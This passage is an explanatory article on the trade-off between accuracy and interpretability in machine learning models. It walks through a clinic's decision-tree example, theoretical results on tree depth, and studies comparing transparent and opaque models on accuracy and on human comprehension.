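| 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 96% |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 6 | 63 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 0.79 | 66% |
| 8 | 255 | 7 | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 58% |

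The last column comes from a separate test, in which the receptionist looks at the informed tree and says whether changing one fact about a patient would change the tree's prediction. Guessing would score 50%.

A deeper informed tree makes fewer mistakes but lowers the receptionist's score. Increasing the depth from two to three avoids three mistakes and lowers her score by five points, while increasing it from four to six avoids one mistake and lowers her score by 18. If the clinic wants her to be right at least 90% of the time, it should choose depth three and accept three more mistakes per 100 patients than the large program makes.

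Delta would be a poor guide to this choice. It is lowest at depth eight, where the tree is hardest to follow, and this is mainly because the ordinary tree gets worse between depths six and eight. The information shifts the whole curve. An informed tree of depth two makes 16 mistakes, which falls between the ordinary trees of depths three and four. The information is therefore worth between one and two extra levels of questions, which a clinic that cares about readability may find more useful than delta.

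Trees of neighbouring depths often differ by one mistake per 100 patients, so the test set has to be large. If exactly one of two trees is right for 5 in every 100 patients, the clinic needs roughly 1,900 test records to tell a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy from chance. It should also choose the depth on one set of records and report the errors on another.

### What a limit on complexity costs

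Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define this kind of curve in general terms. Let c(m) be a model's cost, such as its number of mistakes, and L(m) a score that rises as the model becomes harder to interpret. For each limit ℓ, the researcher finds the model that

minimises c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

The resulting costs, plotted against ℓ, show the price of interpretability for that dataset and type of model. The quantity ℓ could be the number of questions in a tree or the number of inputs in a linear model. In the clinic's table, ℓ is the tree's depth, and the best possible trees make up the curve.

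Models that learn from limited data fall short of that curve. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use this fact to explain why demanding an interpretable model sometimes costs accuracy and sometimes improves it. They leave open what "interpretable" means and assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable, without looking at the training data. A trained model's error then has two parts:

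error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Shrinking the class can't lower this error, and may raise it by removing the best model. The estimation error is the extra error from learning on a limited sample. It tends to be smaller for smaller classes, which have less room to fit noise.

| Ordinary tree | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
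|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Depth 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Depth 8 | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Limiting the clinic's trees to depth six instead of eight adds one approximation mistake and removes three estimation mistakes, so the simpler trees are also more accurate. Limiting them further, to depth two, adds seven approximation mistakes and removes only one estimation mistake, so accuracy falls.

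The balance shifts as data accumulate. Standard bounds on estimation error shrink with the square root of the number of training cases. If the clinic's estimation errors did the same, a hundred times as many records would cut them to a tenth. The depth-eight tree would then make 7.9 mistakes and the depth-six tree 8.6, so the simpler tree would no longer be more accurate. A study on a few hundred cases may therefore find that choosing a simpler model sacrifices no accuracy, even if it would on a few hundred thousand.

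### Whether accuracy has to be paid for

Many in the field believe that greater comprehensibility reduces accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues reproduce a figure from a presentation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that suggests an inherent trade-off between the two. They also quote Caruana and colleagues, who wrote in a 2015 paper on healthcare that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility".

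Some measurements support a modest version of this view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests were the most accurate models, and the best transparent method, Chipper, trailed them by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. Garouani and colleagues call this loss limited, but an accuracy loss close to 5% would not be small in every setting. If a random forest is right 85% of the time and a transparent model 80%, the transparent model makes a third more mistakes.

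Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. Her argument is that a dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and that such a large set is likely to include a simple one. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a tolerance ε, it contains every model h with

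e(h) ≤ e(best model) + ε.

If any model in the set is interpretable, choosing it sacrifices at most ε in accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that the trade-off arises when no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate models. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about how often the set includes a simple model, which depends on the dataset.

Even if the set contains a simple model, the clinic may not find it. Suppose the large program makes ten mistakes and the clinic will accept up to two more. The best possible tree of depth three makes 12, so it qualifies. But the ordinary tree of that depth makes 17 and the informed tree makes 13, so neither of the trees the clinic has found is accurate enough.

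Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the obstacle is the search for a rule. Consider a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "(young and morning) or (older and afternoon) or (missed the last visit and lives far away)". No efficient method can reliably learn accurate rules in this form unless two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Learning becomes efficient if the method may write the same rule as one long list of "this or that or the other" clauses. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are 64,000 possible clauses. The long version makes exactly the same predictions, so requiring the short form adds computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

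A more thorough search does seem to help with decision trees. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary trees, which a program builds one question at a time, with a method that searches for the best small tree as a whole. On 79 yes/no tasks, the whole-tree search produced much smaller trees that performed only slightly worse, but it took up to a hundred times as long. This supports Rudin's claim for trees, since a program could find smaller trees that were nearly as accurate.

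Comparisons with opaque models suggest that simpler models are often, but not always, as accurate. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a study with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp covered nearly 100 benchmark datasets, in areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace the opaque one without a loss of accuracy. On the remaining datasets, roughly 30, it could not, so a researcher with a new dataset still has to measure how much accuracy would be lost.

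### How deep a tree has to be

Whether any small tree can imitate a given classifier is partly a mathematical question. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study it for classifiers with two possible outputs. They consider every tree that uses only tests from a given collection of simple ones, such as "is the patient over 40?". A tree approximates the classifier to within ε if the two disagree on at most a share ε of cases, which means the tree's fidelity is at least 1 − ε.

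If the collection of tests has a finite VC dimension, provably exactly one of three cases holds. An example classifier labels points on a map by whether they lie inside a circle.

- *No tree can approximate the classifier.* Suppose the tests only ask how far east a point lies. A point inside the circle and a point outside it, due north of the first, then always get the same label. If half of all cases lie at each of these two points, every tree is wrong half of the time.
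- *Trees can approximate it, but without any general limit on their depth.* Suppose a test can ask which side of any straight line a point lies on. With enough lines, a tree can follow the circle as closely as anyone likes. But the more tightly the cases crowd around the circle's edge, the more lines it needs.
- *Trees of one fixed depth can approximate it to any accuracy.* Suppose the tests are again straight lines, but no case ever falls within a narrow ring just outside the circle. A polygon that fits inside the ring then separates the two groups perfectly. If the ring's width is a tenth of the circle's radius, eight lines are enough, however the cases are spread. If it is a hundredth, 23 are enough.

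Whole numbers give a simpler example of the case without a limit. The classifier separates zero from the positive numbers, and each test recognises one positive number ("is it 7?"). Half the cases are zero and the rest are spread evenly from 1 to n. To keep the error at 10%, the tree has to recognise 80% of the positive numbers, which takes 8 tests if n is 10 and 800 if n is 1,000.

What is surprising about the theorem is that nothing lies between the last two cases. One might expect some classifiers to need trees that grow slowly as the required accuracy rises, but if any such general limit on depth exists, then a constant limit exists too. The proof runs roughly as follows:

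1. Suppose that, for every possible mix of cases, some tree of depth d does better than guessing by a fixed margin.
2. For any finite set of cases, a theorem from game theory then guarantees a weighted collection of these trees in which a clear majority is right about each case.
3. A fixed number of trees from the collection, r, is enough for a majority vote to be right about every case in the set.
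4. Joining the r trees end to end produces a single tree that computes the vote. Its depth is at most r × d, which does not depend on the accuracy required.
5. A large enough finite set represents the whole population as closely as required, so the same depth works there.

If no depth d meets the condition in the first step, Bressan and colleagues construct a mix of cases that defeats any proposed limit.

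For a real dataset, the theorem does not replace a table like the clinic's. A constant depth can still be large. Thirty trees of depth two, joined in this way, could make a tree of depth 60. The theorem also covers only whether trees exist, not how much data or computing time it takes to find them. And if a classifier has 20 yes/no inputs and the tests can check each of them, a tree of depth 20 can always reproduce it exactly, so the case without a limit can't arise, but that tree could have more than a million endpoints.

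### Accuracy on real datasets

The comparison by Billa and colleagues is one of the largest of its kind. It counts 16 methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes/no tasks, but four appear in both groups, so there are 12 different methods. All are of types that researchers usually call interpretable, so the study can't show how the accuracy of simple models compares with that of an opaque model. It does show what happens when one moves from very simple models to more elaborate ones.

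On the 137 tasks with a numerical outcome, there was a clear trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. Explainable boosting machines were the most accurate, followed closely by symbolic regression, and the two did not differ significantly in their scores. Plain linear models were among the least accurate. Polynomial regression was more accurate than linear models, but only because it added many more terms to the equation.

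On the 79 yes/no tasks, boosting machines had only a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the results of the other methods, including logistic regression and trees of depth six or less, overlapped. A researcher with a yes/no task can therefore reasonably try the most readable model first, although performance on any one dataset could differ a good deal between methods.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets and relatively worse on large ones. Billa and colleagues ruled out a shortage of training time as the main cause. The formulas stayed short even when there were plenty of data, and they suspect that the method's preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis would predict this, since a strict limit on complexity reduces accuracy more once there are enough data to support a more complex model.

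A study has to include opaque models to measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared their own model, XNNTab, with opaque models on seven datasets. XNNTab starts from a neural network. A second network splits the first one's internal activity into separate features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those features. A program then looks for a short rule to describe the cases that activate each feature. The scores below are F1, averaged over the categories in each dataset.

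| Dataset | Better of tree and logistic regression | XGBoost (boosted trees) | XNNTab | Features active per decision in XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.795 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 32 |
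| Cars | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 27 |

The gap between the simple models and XGBoost ranges from 0.015 to 0.19. A simple model is nearly as good as XGBoost for credit but is not a serious alternative for gestures, and an average over the seven would obscure that difference.

Elhadri and colleagues describe XNNTab as fully interpretable and conclude that it gives up very little performance. Each rule has only about two conditions, but a single decision about forest cover involves 115 active features, or around 250 conditions if every feature has a rule. The rules are also incomplete. The published examples for the income data cover between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate the feature. A reader who relied on them would be following an approximation of the model, much as with any explanation produced after training.

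A similar question arises about KernelICL, a method that Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tested on 55 yes/no datasets. It replaces the last step of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = Σ wᵢ yᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, and the weight wᵢ increases with the similarity the model computes between that case and the new one. Anyone can look up which past cases produced a prediction and how much each contributed.

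The three main versions averaged 82.79% to 82.88% accuracy. The original foundation model, TabICL, reached 83.33% when it combined many runs and 83.05% with a single run. The three versions were therefore at most about half a percentage point less accurate than TabICL, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

The weights are usually spread over too many cases for anyone to check. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity,

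exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ),

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be spread just as widely. For the most concentrated of the three versions, it averaged 11.9% of the training cases, and for the other two almost 29%. With 1,000 past patients, that would be like consulting 119 of them, or nearly 290, for each prediction.

When the method could use only five past cases per prediction, few enough for a person to read, accuracy fell to 81.28%. That is about 12% more mistakes than the combined runs of TabICL made. This increase is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost for comprehensibility than half a point. Miftachov and colleagues present the number of cases as a setting users can adjust to suit themselves.

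Even with five cases, a reader would not know why the model treats them as similar, because a large neural network computes the similarity. KernelICL opens only the last step of a prediction to inspection. On a diabetes dataset, the chosen cases resembled the new patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors, which is reassuring. But the study did not test whether people could use the cases to predict the model's output or find its mistakes.

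### What people find easy to follow

Counting features or questions can miss differences that matter to a reader. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two decision trees that distinguish two species of iris. Each tree has depth two, contains three questions and misclassifies two of 50 flowers. The first question in one tree already separates the species well, while the first question in the other separates them badly and the later questions make up for it. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that people read a model step by step, so a model whose early steps make sense by themselves should be easier to follow.

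They illustrate this with a formula that estimates a child's age from standardised height and weight:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

The formula's average squared error is 0.25. A reader who starts with height alone has an error of 1.13 after the first step. One who starts with weight alone has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from ignoring both, because the formula then appears to predict that heavier children are younger. The final model is the same either way. It is plausible that readers find one order easier, but showing this would take an experiment, since the example shows only that the intermediate models differ in accuracy.

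Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested people using two prediction tasks from public policy, which were to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Tutors and tax inspectors could deal with only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers measured precision in the top quarter (the share of flagged cases there that were correct) as well as overall accuracy.

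| Model | Pupils, accuracy | Pupils, top quarter | Houses, accuracy | Houses, top quarter | Used in the study with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 | no |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 | yes |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 | no |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 | yes |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 | yes |

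The best opaque model was only about one point more accurate overall than the best interpretable one. In the top quarter, the two models did equally well for pupils but differed by seven points for houses. The size of the trade-off therefore depended on the score used, even with the same models and data.

The human study had 168 participants from schools for the first task and 168 from the property business for the second. Each saw one opaque and one interpretable model, in random order. Everyone received an overview of each model's most important features. They also saw the tree diagram or linear formula for the interpretable model, and some saw a SHAP chart for the random forest. Participants then predicted the model's output for one case and named the model's most important feature overall.

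The opaque and interpretable models did not differ significantly on either question. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. With the tree, many participants named the feature in its first question, or in one of its last, as the most important, even though the overview showed otherwise. If readers give the first question this much weight, then Bertsimas and colleagues have a point, and a tree that begins with its most informative question should mislead fewer readers.

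Bell and colleagues conclude that neither side of the debate is right in general, and that an opaque model can be as explainable to its users as an interpretable one. The result is good evidence against judging comprehensibility by the type of model, because specific models differed significantly from one another. It is weaker evidence that the two types are equally easy to follow. Participants answered each question once per model, which gives 160 answers per type and task, so chance could produce a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between the types. Some participants also misread the second question and named the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown.

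The opaque model in the study was the random forest. For houses, its precision in the top quarter was the same as the tree's. XGBoost had the seven-point advantage, but no participant saw it. The study therefore doesn't show that the most accurate model was also the easiest to follow.

The questions covered only part of what people want from a comprehensible model. Bell and colleagues compare their participants to people who can operate a television without knowing how it produces a picture. That kind of understanding may be enough for a teacher who needs to predict which pupils the model will flag, but not for an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden input.
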